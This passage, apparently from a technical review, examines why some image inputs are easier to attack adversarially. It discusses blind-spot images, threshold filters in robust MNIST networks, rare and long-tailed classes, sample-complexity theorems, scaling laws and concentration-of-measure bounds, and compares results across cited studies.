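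A researcher could separate the two explanations by checking whether far images that don't resemble any other class are also easy to attack. The distance groups of Zhang and colleagues mix these images with far images that do resemble another class. Matching images by the network's confidence may not control well for closeness to the boundary. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) trained a separate network to predict which images are easiest and hardest to attack. This network did better than simple measures of the model's uncertainty, and Raina and Gales concluded that uncertainty is an inadequate stand-in for an image's distance to the boundary.

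They also tested their predictor on classifiers it had not been trained on, and the results suggest that some images are easier to attack whatever the network. These images may simply be difficult to classify because they are blurred, oddly cropped or drawn in an unusual way. Such images are also likely to be far from their neighbours, and a network may get them right in training only by memorising them. Zhang and colleagues removed the images that the network misclassified, but that leaves in any difficult images that it classified correctly.

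Difficulty explains differences between datasets less convincingly, because a harder task can be easier to defend. Ding, Lui and colleagues reduced the Fashion-MNIST pictures to their outlines, which are harder to recognise. The accuracy of ordinary networks fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained ones rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

### Blind spots

A more direct test of claim (b) is to attack an image, move it away from the training data without changing what it shows, and attack it again. The image serves as its own control because the digit is about as legible after the move as before. Zhang and colleagues called the places where such images land blind spots. A blind-spot image is a new starting input rather than an adversarial example, because the network classifies it correctly. People also recognise it easily, but it lies far from every training example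 and a small alteration is enough to fool the network.

To make blind-spot images, they changed every pixel of a test image by the same rule,

x′ = αx + β

with pixel values running from −0.5 to 0.5. A factor α below 1 lowers the contrast, and a positive β brightens the whole image. On the scale from 0 to 1, setting α = 0.9 and β = 0 changes black from 0 to 0.05 and white from 1 to 0.95. Adding β = 0.05 puts black at 0.10 and white back at 1. Across six combinations of the two settings, the MNIST network's accuracy stayed between 98.1% and 98.5%.

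Multiplying the digits' pixels by 0.9 made the classifier much less robust. At the usual budget of 0.3, the attack succeeded on 9.7% of the original digits and 75.2% of the scaled ones.

Most of that increase comes from the lower contrast. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.3 can cover more of the difference between ink and background when that difference has shrunk to 0.9. When Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by also scaling the budget by 0.9, to 0.27, the success rate fell to 15.2%, which is still higher than 9.7%, but not by much. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2020 study, also found that contrast matters when networks are trained separately at each contrast level. The networks were about equally accurate, and higher-contrast images were mostly more robust, although in several cases the order reversed at larger budgets.

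The shift of 0.05 made every pixel slightly brighter and changed nothing else, but the success rate rose from 15.2% to 82.5%. Contrast can't explain the rise, because the difference between ink and background stayed at 0.9 and the budget stayed at 0.27.

### Grey backgrounds and threshold filters

The reason probably lies in how the MNIST network had become robust. When Mądry and colleagues inspected it, they found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of these had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter turns a pixel value x into

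max(0, a·x − b)

where a and b are constants fixed by training. The output is zero for any pixel darker than b/a. Suppose this threshold is a little above 0.3. An attacker can then raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, using the whole budget, and the rest of the network receives exactly the same zero as before. If the background starts at 0.05, the same change takes it to 0.35, and the alteration gets through.

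If this explanation is right, the success rate should depend on the brightest level to which the attacker can raise the background, which is the starting level plus the budget. The table orders nine of Zhang and colleagues' thirteen published results by that sum, so the prediction can be checked against their success rates.

| Contrast α | Background | Budget | Background + budget | Attack success rate |
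|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.20% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.50% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 93.65% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 94.85% |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.45% |

The other four results have sums between 0.45 and 0.60 and success rates above 98%, and their success rates also rise with the sum. Sorting the results by contrast alone or by budget alone does not give this order. The success rate rises most steeply just above a sum of 0.3, which equals the budget used in training. The shift also made the white strokes harder to darken, since they started from 1 rather than 0.95, so the extra successes probably came from the background rather than the strokes.

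Tests on unmodified digits agree with this. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked a published version of the same model and measured the smallest change that fooled it on each image. The median was 0.34. In the table, attacks also succeed on about half of the images when the background and the budget add up to 0.34, although the budget is only 0.24 of that and the background is the other 0.10.

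Schott and colleagues also trained a network on digits whose pixels they had rounded to black or white, without using adversarial examples. Its median was also 0.34, and it kept 64% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, compared with 0% for an ordinary network and 88% for the adversarially trained one. Thresholding therefore seems to provide much of the robustness by itself. It gives no protection against large changes to a few pixels. The adversarially trained network typically failed after changes to 4 pixels, while the ordinary one withstood changes to about 9.

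Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, had already used the threshold filters to design an attack. They added the same constant to every pixel, without any search, and found that the robust MNIST network lost accuracy faster than an undefended one. They too called the weakness a "blindspot", but traced it to the first layer rather than to distance from the training data.

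Threshold filters may not be the whole explanation. In a certified MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues tested at a budget of 0.1, the attack success rate also rose steadily with the background plus the budget, from 2.15% at a sum of 0.10 to 86.35% at 0.20. That network was trained with a different method and may resist small changes to black pixels differently. Gavrikov (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, found many thresholding filters in the first layers of robust models. But *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, a 2019 study of MNIST networks, found no consistent relation between the number of such filters and a network's performance.

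### The distance score misses the blind spots

By definition, a blind-spot image is far from the training examples. Zhang and colleagues checked this with their own distance score, hoping to use it to detect such images. On MNIST digits with α = 0.7 and no shift, the attack succeeds 98.6% of the time at the usual budget and 82.45% at the scaled one, yet the distribution of distances hardly differed from that of the original digits. The same was true of Fashion-MNIST at α = 0.9. They concluded that they couldn't reliably detect the change.

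Attack success rose from about 10% to nearly 100% while the distance barely changed, so distance can't explain the increase. This is a serious problem for claim (b) as they measured it. It also means that their best-known examples of blind spots don't clearly meet their own definition.

The threshold filters are a likely reason for the failure. A background of 0.15 is below a threshold of 0.3, so the first layer turns it into the same zeros as a black background, which removes the difference that makes the image easy to attack. The embedding then changes little, which would keep both the distance and the accuracy about the same.

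Background brightness is a much simpler measure and would have caught these images, because MNIST backgrounds are black. But a developer would have to know in advance that background brightness affects this network. The images also move in pixel space. When α is 0.7, a digit made only of black and white pixels moves by 0.15 × √784 = 4.2. For colour photographs, however, pixel distance mostly reflects harmless differences.

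Zhang and colleagues also estimated that about half of the CIFAR-10 test images are already in blind spots, but they don't give a distance beyond which an image counts as being in one. According to their figures, the network either misclassifies or can be made to misclassify 46% of the test images, so the estimate seems to be a count of these failures. If so, it can't be evidence that a lack of nearby training data caused them.

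### What happens if the training data include grey backgrounds?

The threshold explanation and the coverage explanation are compatible. Training may have set the network's threshold just above 0.3 because every training digit had a black background, so no example required a higher one. In that case, the weakness comes from a gap in the training data, even though the distance score doesn't detect it. Training on digits with grey backgrounds should then remove the weakness.

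An experiment by Ding, Lui and colleagues comes close to this test, although they ran it for another purpose. They lowered the contrast of MNIST digits with the same rule as Zhang and colleagues, without a shift, but did so in the training images as well as the test images. At α = 0.932, the network withstood the attack on 94.9% of the test images. The background plus the budget is 0.334 here. Judging from the table above, roughly 40% of attacks would succeed at that value on the network trained only on black backgrounds. The comparison is loose because the networks and attacks differ, but the gap is large. It suggests that a small loss of contrast makes a network easier to attack mainly when the training data don't include it.

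This is the best support for claim (b) among the MNIST results, but it only shows that coverage mattered along one direction, background brightness, in which the network had learned to rely on a narrow margin. General distance from the training set did little to identify that direction.

### The same pictures with different pixel values

Most of the experiments by Ding, Lui and colleagues are evidence against the idea that inputs far from the training data are easier to attack, because robustness changed even though no test image became less well covered by the training data. In these experiments, the team transformed a whole dataset, trained a new network on it and tested that network on test images transformed in the same way. The images still showed the same things, and each test image was still covered by the same training images.

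One transformation, saturation, pushes pixel values towards 0 and 1:

x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image is unchanged, and as p grows, each pixel's value in each colour channel approaches its minimum or maximum. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, raising p from 2 to 16 increased robust accuracy from 43.2% to 79.7%, while lowering p to 1, which pulls the values towards mid-grey, reduced it to 33.0%. Raising p to 16 reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy on unaltered images only from 85.4% to 80.0%, and ordinary networks remained about as accurate.

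Saturation could help because it enlarges the differences between pixels that the network can use, while the attacker's budget stays fixed. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values of 0.48 and 0.52. An attacker with a budget of 0.031 can raise the first to 0.511 and lower the second to 0.489, which reverses the difference between them. After saturation at p = 16, the pixels are at about 0.17 and 0.83, and the same budget can only reduce the difference from about 0.66 to 0.60.

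Ding, Lui and colleagues found that smoothing the edges of MNIST digits, so that more pixels were grey, left ordinary accuracy stable but made robustness harder to achieve. Brightening or darkening CIFAR-10 images, as a different camera exposure would, also changed robust accuracy considerably. They warned that a training method may therefore look more or less robust on a benchmark than on images from another camera.

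They also proved that an invertible transformation can't change the lowest error any classifier could achieve on unaltered inputs, but can change that best classifier's error under attack. In their example, inputs are spread evenly over a cube with d dimensions. If the class depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds ½, an attacker can change the answer for a share of inputs equal to 2ε. Now rearrange the inputs so that the class depends on whether the sum of all the coordinates exceeds d/2. The share becomes at least

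1 − 1 / (4dε²)

For d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the share rises from 6.3% to at least 91.7%. In both cases, the density is the same everywhere and the classifier is perfect on unaltered inputs. Only the arrangement of the classes differs, so density can't explain the change.

Ding, Lui and colleagues looked for a simple property of the data that would explain their experimental results, but left the question open. Saturated pixels leave an attacker less room, because values can't go below 0 or above 1, but letting the attack exceed those limits made no notable difference. The distance between classes was a better candidate, since it usually rose with robustness. But robustness still differed when they rescaled the original and black-and-white versions of MNIST to have the same distance between classes as a smoothed version, 7.12. The networks withstood attacks on 91.3% of the smoothed digits,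 94.6% of the originals and 98.6% of the black-and-white ones.

### Evidence since 2019

No one appears to have repeated the distance comparison on the robust networks that now lead RobustBench. The networks in the original comparison date from 2017 to 2019, and today's best are far more robust on CIFAR-10, so the trend may differ in strength or shape. Later studies have mostly looked at whole datasets. For example, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 comparison of vision models, relates robustness to the volume and curation of the training data, not to how far each input lies from it.

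The original interpretation has nevertheless spread. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness in *It Is All About Data*, and say the blind-spot attack takes its starting images from low-density regions. They omit the finding that the distance score couldn't separate those images from ordinary ones. They do warn that most papers in the field experiment only on images and study one property of the data at a time, although such properties are hard to change independently.

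In the closest later experiment, Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network from RobustBench that had been trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 per input value. They instead limited the Euclidean length of the change to √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, and the network's accuracy under attack fell below 5%. Their examples of successful attacks include training images, so an image can still be vulnerable to small changes when its distance from the training data is zero.

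Hagai and Weiss understate the change when they describe the new alterations as only slightly different from those in training. The new limit allows every alteration the old one did and many more, including large changes to a few pixels. It is also more than three times the Euclidean limit of 0.5 that RobustBench uses. The experiment shows that closeness to the training data protects, at most, against the kind of alteration used in training.

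They also proved a result that suggests a better measure than plain distance, at least for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Let d₀ be an input's distance to the closest training example of its own class and d₁ its distance to the closest example of any other class. The classifier gives the right answer under every change with a Euclidean length below

(d₁ − d₀) / 2

An input at distance 10 from its own class and 14 from the nearest other class can withstand any change shorter than 2. An input at distances 1 and 1.2 is ten times as close to the training data, but it is guaranteed to withstand only changes shorter than 0.1. The guarantee here depends on how much closer an input is to its own class than to any other, but the distance score of Zhang and colleagues does not use the neighbours' labels.

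## Are rare groups less robust, and does more data help?

Claim (c) is that groups with few training examples are less robust. A group can be a class, such as trucks, or an unlabelled subgroup within a class, such as trucks seen from underneath. After adversarial training, rare groups of both kinds usually do worse under attack than common ones. But researchers have closed much of the gap between classes by changing the training procedure without adding examples, so a shortage of examples explains only part of the gap.

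### What makes an example atypical

Counting examples is easy for classes but not for subgroups, because nobody has labelled them. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for rare examples indirectly, using the memorization value. For training example i in the training set S, this is

mem(i) = Pr[ h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S ] − Pr[ h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S without example i ]

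where h is the trained network and the probabilities come from the randomness of training. Suppose networks label a photograph of an unusual bird correctly 98% of the time when it is in the training set and 30% of the time when it isn't. Its memorization value is 0.68. For a typical truck the two figures might be 99% and 98%, which gives 0.01.

Measuring this directly for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes of 500 training images each. Each network was trained on a random 70% of the images, so about 2,800 networks had trained on any given image and 1,200 had not. The difference in accuracy on that image between the two groups estimates its memorization value. A version that needed less computation, which kept one network's embedding and retrained only the last layer,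 failed to find the memorized examples.

In ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,298 test images on which accuracy depended strongly on exactly one memorized training image, usually one that looked similar. This suggests that many subgroups have only one example in the training set.

An image can have a high memorization value even where data are plentiful. Images with high values were a mixture of atypical examples (those hard to predict from the rest of the training set), outliers and mislabelled images, and a mislabelled image can lie in the densest part of its class. An odd image can also have a low value if it resembles no other class, because networks label it correctly without having been trained on it.

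### Fitting rare images without becoming robust on them

In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) asked whether adversarial training makes networks robust on atypical images. They counted a CIFAR-100 training image as atypical if its memorization value was above 0.15, as about 40% were. Typical training images had values below 0.02. A test image counted as atypical if removing one of the atypical training images lowered the network's chance of classifying the test image correctly by more than 0.15.

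The table gives their results for a ResNet18 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The network in the last row trained only on the typical and atypical images, without those in between.

| Images | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical, training | about 100% | about 80% |
| Atypical, test | about 40% | about 10% |
| Typical, test | 85% | 44% |

The network learned the atypical training images, including most of their altered versions. As it did so, its accuracy on unaltered atypical test images rose to about 40%, but its robust accuracy on them stayed near 10% throughout training. The attack success rate was about 75% for atypical test images and 48% for typical ones.

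This supports claim (c) for subgroups, but the typical images were easy as well as common. Xu and colleagues excluded images from the typical test group if ordinary networks label them correctly less than 80% of the time. The difference in robustness could therefore come from how common the images are or how easy they are.

The atypical images also made the network worse on typical ones. A network trained without them reached 92% accuracy and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images, compared with 85% and 44% when they were included. Xu and colleagues attribute this to atypical images that resemble another class. For example, a network that learns to label an apple-like plate as a plate has more trouble recognising apples. In ordinary training, including atypical images did not make the network worse on typical ones.

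Mislabelled examples are an extreme case of the same problem. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that fitting them can make a classifier vulnerable almost everywhere. Suppose all inputs fall into 100 equally likely balls of radius ρ, each containing a single class, and 1% of the training labels are wrong at random. With about 76,000 training examples, there is a 95% chance that every ball contains a mislabelled one. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker who can move inputs by up to 2ρ can move any input onto a mislabelled example. A classifier that fits the training set perfectly gives the wrong answer there. More data makes this worse, because a larger training set contains more mislabelled examples.

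Few photographs are likely to be close enough together for the theorem to apply at 8/255, and Sanyal and colleagues say that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than label errors alone would make them. They did find mislabelled images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained networks did not fit some of these, which helps robustness, but they also did not fit some rare images that were correctly labelled. Adversarial training apparently doesn't separate an unusual dog from a cat labelled "dog". Xu and colleagues' networks did fit nearly all their rare training images, perhaps because the data or the length of training differed, but this made them almost no more robust on similar test images.

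### Why unbalanced classes make the rare ones weaker

Researchers can directly control how rare a class is by removing some of its training images. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, did this with CIFAR-10 so that the classes shrank steadily from the first to the last. At an imbalance ratio of 50, meaning the largest class is 50 times the size of the smallest, the training set keeps all 5,000 airplane images but only 100 truck images.

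Removing images unevenly from CIFAR-10's classes changes both the total number of images and the balance between classes. To separate the two effects, Wu and colleagues also trained a network on a balanced set with the same total number of images as the unbalanced one. In every class, this network was less robust than one trained on all of CIFAR-10, so having fewer images does reduce robustness. In the unbalanced set, robust accuracy fell from the common classes to the rare ones, but the common classes were more robust than in either balanced set. They had no more images than in full CIFAR-10, so the imbalance itself must have helped them. A network biased towards "airplane" tends to keep that label when an attacker alters an image of an airplane, but it also applies the label too readily to altered trucks.

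Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, worked out this bias for two classes. Each of an input's n values follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at η for the common class and −η for the rare one, and the common class is r times as frequent. If the attacker can change each value by ε < η, the best ordinary classifier errs under attack on the following share of the rare class:

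Φ( −√n·(η − ε) + ln r / (2√n·η) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal value is below z. For the classifier with the lowest overall error under attack, the share is

Φ( −√n·(η − ε) + ln r / (2√n·(η − ε)) )

With n = 2, η = 1 and ε = 0.5, both classifiers err on 24% of each class under attack when the classes are equally frequent. When one class is five times as frequent as the other, the ordinary classifier errs on 45% of the rare class under attack and the robust one on 67%. The attack pushes the classes closer together, so the robust classifier relies more on how frequent each class is.

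Both classifiers in this theorem are derived from the exact distribution, so collecting more data in the same proportions would not help the rare class. Its errors come from minimising the average error over an unbalanced population. Cho and colleagues saw the same effect on unbalanced CIFAR-10 with a small budget of 2/255. Adversarial training made the network more robust overall, but less robust on the rare classes than ordinary training did.

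### Correcting the imbalance

A simple correction, the balanced softmax loss, compensates for class size during training. If zᵢ is the network's score for class i and nᵢ is the number of training images in that class, the loss for an image of class y is

−log [ n_y^τ · exp(z_y) / Σ nᵢ^τ · exp(zᵢ) ]

where τ sets the strength of the correction. With τ = 1, 5,000 airplanes and 100 trucks, "airplane" gets a 50-fold advantage over "truck" during training. The network must give trucks higher scores to overcome it, and the advantage disappears when the network is in use.

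Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, found that this correction provided most of the benefit of a more complicated method by Wu and colleagues. On unbalanced CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on unaltered images from 54.9% to 70.2%, but robust accuracy only from 26.8% to 29.5%. Varying the training images, for example by rotating or recolouring them, added several more points, which Yue and colleagues attribute to the greater diversity of examples.

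Cho and colleagues added a second step, self-distillation. They built a balanced training set by repeating images from rare classes and dropping images from common ones. With 100 truck images and an imbalance ratio of 50, each class in this set has 2,500 images, so each truck image appears about 25 times. They adversarially trained a "teacher" network on this set. They then trained the final network on the original unbalanced set with the balanced softmax loss, plus a term that pulls its answers on altered images towards the teacher's answers on the unaltered ones.

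The table compares robust accuracy at 8/255 under PGD, an attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet. The imbalance ratio is 50 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for the other two. The rare classes are the smallest 1, 10 and 20 classes respectively.

| Dataset | Classes | Plain adversarial training | Balanced softmax | With self-distillation |
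|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All | 29.3% | 35.9% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rare | 1.0% | 22.0% | 36.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | All | 17.3% | 18.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Rare | 7.7% | 12.4% | 17.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | All | 14.2% | 15.4% | 17.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Rare | 5.4% | 13.0% | 16.0% |

Robust accuracy on trucks rose from 1.0% to 36.9% with the same 100 photographs, so most of the original gap came from how the training procedure used the data. These figures may be too high, because Cho and colleagues tested the rare classes only with PGD. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, self-distillation's overall robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 38.9% to 34.3%. Wu and colleagues had found that some corrections for imbalance make PGD less effective without making the classifier more robust. One of these, which rescales the last layer's weights, raised robust accuracy under PGD from 29.3% to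 39.1% but left it at about 28% under AutoAttack.

Having very few examples of a class still reduces robustness. With self-distillation on CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 5, where the smallest class has 100 images, robust accuracy was 20.9% on the rare classes and 24.1% overall. At a ratio of 50, where the smallest class has 10 images, it was 5.2% on the rare classes and 16.7% overall.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, correct the imbalance by giving rare classes a larger perturbation budget during adversarial training and common classes a smaller one, which moves the boundary away from the rare classes. In a two-class model like that of Cho and colleagues, they proved that the right budgets can cancel the imbalance completely. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10, their method raised robust accuracy on the smallest 80% of classes from 13.3% to 16.3% with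 plain adversarial training, and from 18.8% to 23.3% with balanced softmax and varied training images.

### Rare classes and hard classes

A class can also be weak because it is hard to distinguish from others. Wu and colleagues found that birds, cats and deer in CIFAR-10 were clearly less robust than the other classes, even though every class had 5,000 training images. Under attack, the images of these classes were widely scattered in the network's embedding, and the cats partly overlapped with other classes. Trucks are a favourable test of self-distillation because they are not among the classes that are weak when the data are balanced.

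Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TAET*, use loss instead of class size to choose which classes to strengthen, because a method that only counts images would overlook the cats. They train the network on unaltered images for 40 rounds, then switch to adversarial training with a loss that weights every class equally and penalises large differences between classes. They judge the result by balanced robustness, the average of each class's robust accuracy.

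The table gives their results under PGD for the five smallest classes of CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 10, ordered from largest to smallest.

| Class | Plain adversarial training | Balanced softmax | TAET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 14.7% | 23.0% | 23.7% |
| Frog | 17.7% | 27.0% | 34.8% |
| Horse | 19.3% | 21.7% | 32.5% |
| Ship | 17.1% | 21.7% | 36.3% |
| Truck | 10.0% | 19.0% | 27.0% |

Larger classes aren't consistently more robust here. With TAET, dogs are the least robust of the five classes despite being the most common, and ships are the most robust despite being the second rarest. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 278 dogs and 100 trucks, so differences of a few points between classes may be due to chance, but the 12.6-point difference between dogs and ships is probably too large for that.

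The gains were much smaller on a real medical dataset of 10,015 skin lesion images in seven diagnostic categories, the largest about 59 times the size of the smallest. Balanced robustness under AutoAttack was 21.0% with balanced softmax and 21.7% with TAET. Guessing would give about 14%. Wang and colleagues found that results for the two rarest diagnoses varied greatly with every method.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues retested TAET on CIFAR-100, where it reached 13.2% robust accuracy on the smaller classes, compared with 18.8% for balanced softmax with varied training images. The ranking of these methods therefore seems to depend on the dataset, the network and the way the training images are varied. In *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier methods for treating each class in isolation. Their method measures which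 classes a network confuses under attack and strengthens the boundaries between them. Those confusions are probably a better guide to weak classes than the number of images in each class, but a developer has to attack the network to find them.

### How many more examples does robustness need?

Even with perfectly balanced classes, a classifier can have enough data to be accurate but too little to be robust. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two classes that form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. The centres are at distance √d from the origin, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4). A single training example is then enough for an ordinary error rate of at most 1%. For the same error rate under attack, it is enough to have

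n ≥ c · ε² · √d

examples, where c is a constant and ε is at most ¼ but not extremely small. They also proved that no learning method can manage with many fewer. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the error rate under attack is close to 50%, as bad as always giving the same answer.

For example, suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. If a linear classifier uses one training example from the positive class as its weights, a new positive input scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so its score is almost never negative. But the weights have an average size of about 4.1, most of which is noise from the one training example. An attacker with ε = 0.25 can therefore lower the score by 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 10,200, which fools the classifier on about half of all inputs. Averaging four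 examples halves the noise in the weights. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,400 and fools the classifier on fewer than one input in a thousand.

The requirement grows with the square root of the dimension, so 10,000 times as many dimensions require about 100 times as many examples. Madan and colleagues saw a much steeper increase with uniform data. In the Gaussian model, the extra examples average out the noise in the weights, so they help even if they don't fill gaps in the training set.

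The theorem may explain the results on atypical images. Xu and colleagues argue that each rare subgroup is like a dataset with one or a few examples, which can be enough for a correct answer but not for a robust one.

The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every coordinate is either 1 or −1, much as the pixels of MNIST digits are nearly all black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 does not. This helps explain why thresholding worked so well on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted almost all the altered training images but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images, which they took as evidence that data were lacking.

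### Hundreds of millions of generated images

Researchers have since supplied the extra data with generative models. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much this helps on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. To the results they fitted formulas such as

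L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is a loss that combines errors on unaltered and altered images, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and it is higher when the generated images are less realistic.

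Bartoldson and colleagues used the formulas to choose the size of a new network and its training set. The network reached 73.7% robust accuracy, about 3 points above the previous best. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%. The generators had themselves learned from the small CIFAR-10 dataset, so this gain did not require millions of new photographs. But the researchers judged the quality of the generated images by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares whole collections of images, so a good score doesn't show that the generators covered the rare kinds well.

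The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfectly realistic generated images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the researchers used to train their best network. These predictions extrapolate far beyond the networks they trained.

To find out why there might be a limit, the researchers examined the 2,629 altered test images that their best network misclassified. Three of the researchers and GPT-4, a language model that can also interpret images, tried to label them. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images no longer fitted their original labels. In 39% of those, the alteration had made the object look like a different class, and most of the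 people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The researchers estimate human accuracy on the full set at 90.5%, close to the predicted limit, assuming that people would correctly label every altered image that the network got right. This estimate is rough because there were only three labellers, all from the research team. Invalid images explain only a minority of the network's errors, since the labellers could still recognise the images in the other 1,902 cases, about 72% of the total.

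By July 2026, RobustBench's best figure was 75.28%, only 1.6 points higher than theirs. That fits the prediction of slow growth, but it is a weak test of the predicted limit, because the best figure is still about 15 points below it.

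## Does high dimension make weak regions unavoidable?

A developer can map weak regions from the training data only if some inputs are near a weak region and others aren't. Several theorems suggest that in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every input is close to an error, whatever the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues show this for data on spheres. But the theorems assume that each class is spread thinly through the whole space, which isn't true of photographs. Even so, most photographs are close to the regions that real classifiers assign to each class, for reasons that the theorems don't explain.

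### Half of a cube is close to almost everything

In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that holds at least half the probability is close to almost all the rest. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. For example, images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 fill a cube with sides of length 1. They can be split into a dark half and a bright half, with the border where the values add up to 1,536. An image's signed distance from the border is its sum minus 1,536, divided by √3072. For random images, this distance has a standard deviation of only √(1/12) ≈ 0.29, however many dimensions there are. More than 99.9% of random images are therefore within 1 of the border, although two random images are typically 22.6 apart.

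Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved that something similar holds for every possible border. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube (only one class can have more). Let U be the peak density of the class, on a scale where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. For a random input from the class, the probability that the classifier misclassifies it or changes its answer within a Euclidean distance ε is at least

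1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The exp(−2πε²) in the published theorem is a misprint. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects it using the proof.

The proof starts from the inputs that the classifier assigns to other classes, which fill at least half the cube. By concentration of measure, the inputs within ε of these fill all but a share exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube. Safe inputs must lie in the remaining share. The class's density is at most U everywhere, so the probability that one of its inputs is safe is at most U times that share.

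At ε = 1 and U = 1, the remaining share is about 0.0069, so at least 99.3% of the class's inputs are misclassified or within distance 1 of an input that is classified differently. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects how visible the change is. A change of length 1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by about 4.6 on the 0–255 scale, compared with about 0.7 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

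The theorem covers every change in a classifier's answer, including correct ones. If the true classes are the dark and bright halves of the cube, a perfect classifier changes its answer at the border because the class itself changes there. In that case the theorem shows that the classes are too close together for any classifier to separate them robustly, rather than revealing a flaw in the classifier.

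The choice of norm also matters. If ε limits the largest change to any single value, the same formula applies, but at 8/255 it gives a lower bound of about −4 even when U = 1, which is uninformative for a probability. Even a better proof could not guarantee a high probability for every classifier, because in the evenly filled cube of Ding, Lui and colleagues, an attacker with this budget could change the class of only 6.3% of inputs when the class depended on a single value.

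### How the peak density empties the bound

With U = 1,000 and ε = 1, the formula gives 1 − 6.9 = −5.9, so the theorem again guarantees nothing. Raising the budget to 1.5 would bring the guarantee back to 91%, but classes of photographs have peaks far above 1,000. Suppose every image in a class is dark, with all its values in the lower half of their range. The class then fits into a region with 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the cube's volume, so U is at least 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. The bound stays negative until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random images.

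If images lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to each image, which gives the surface some thickness and makes U finite. But photographs in a CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 ways, so a thin layer around them would fill a tiny share of the cube, and U would still be enormous. Shafahi and colleagues also consider a classifier that can answer "don't know", but an attacker could make it useless by pushing images into the region where it declines to answer.

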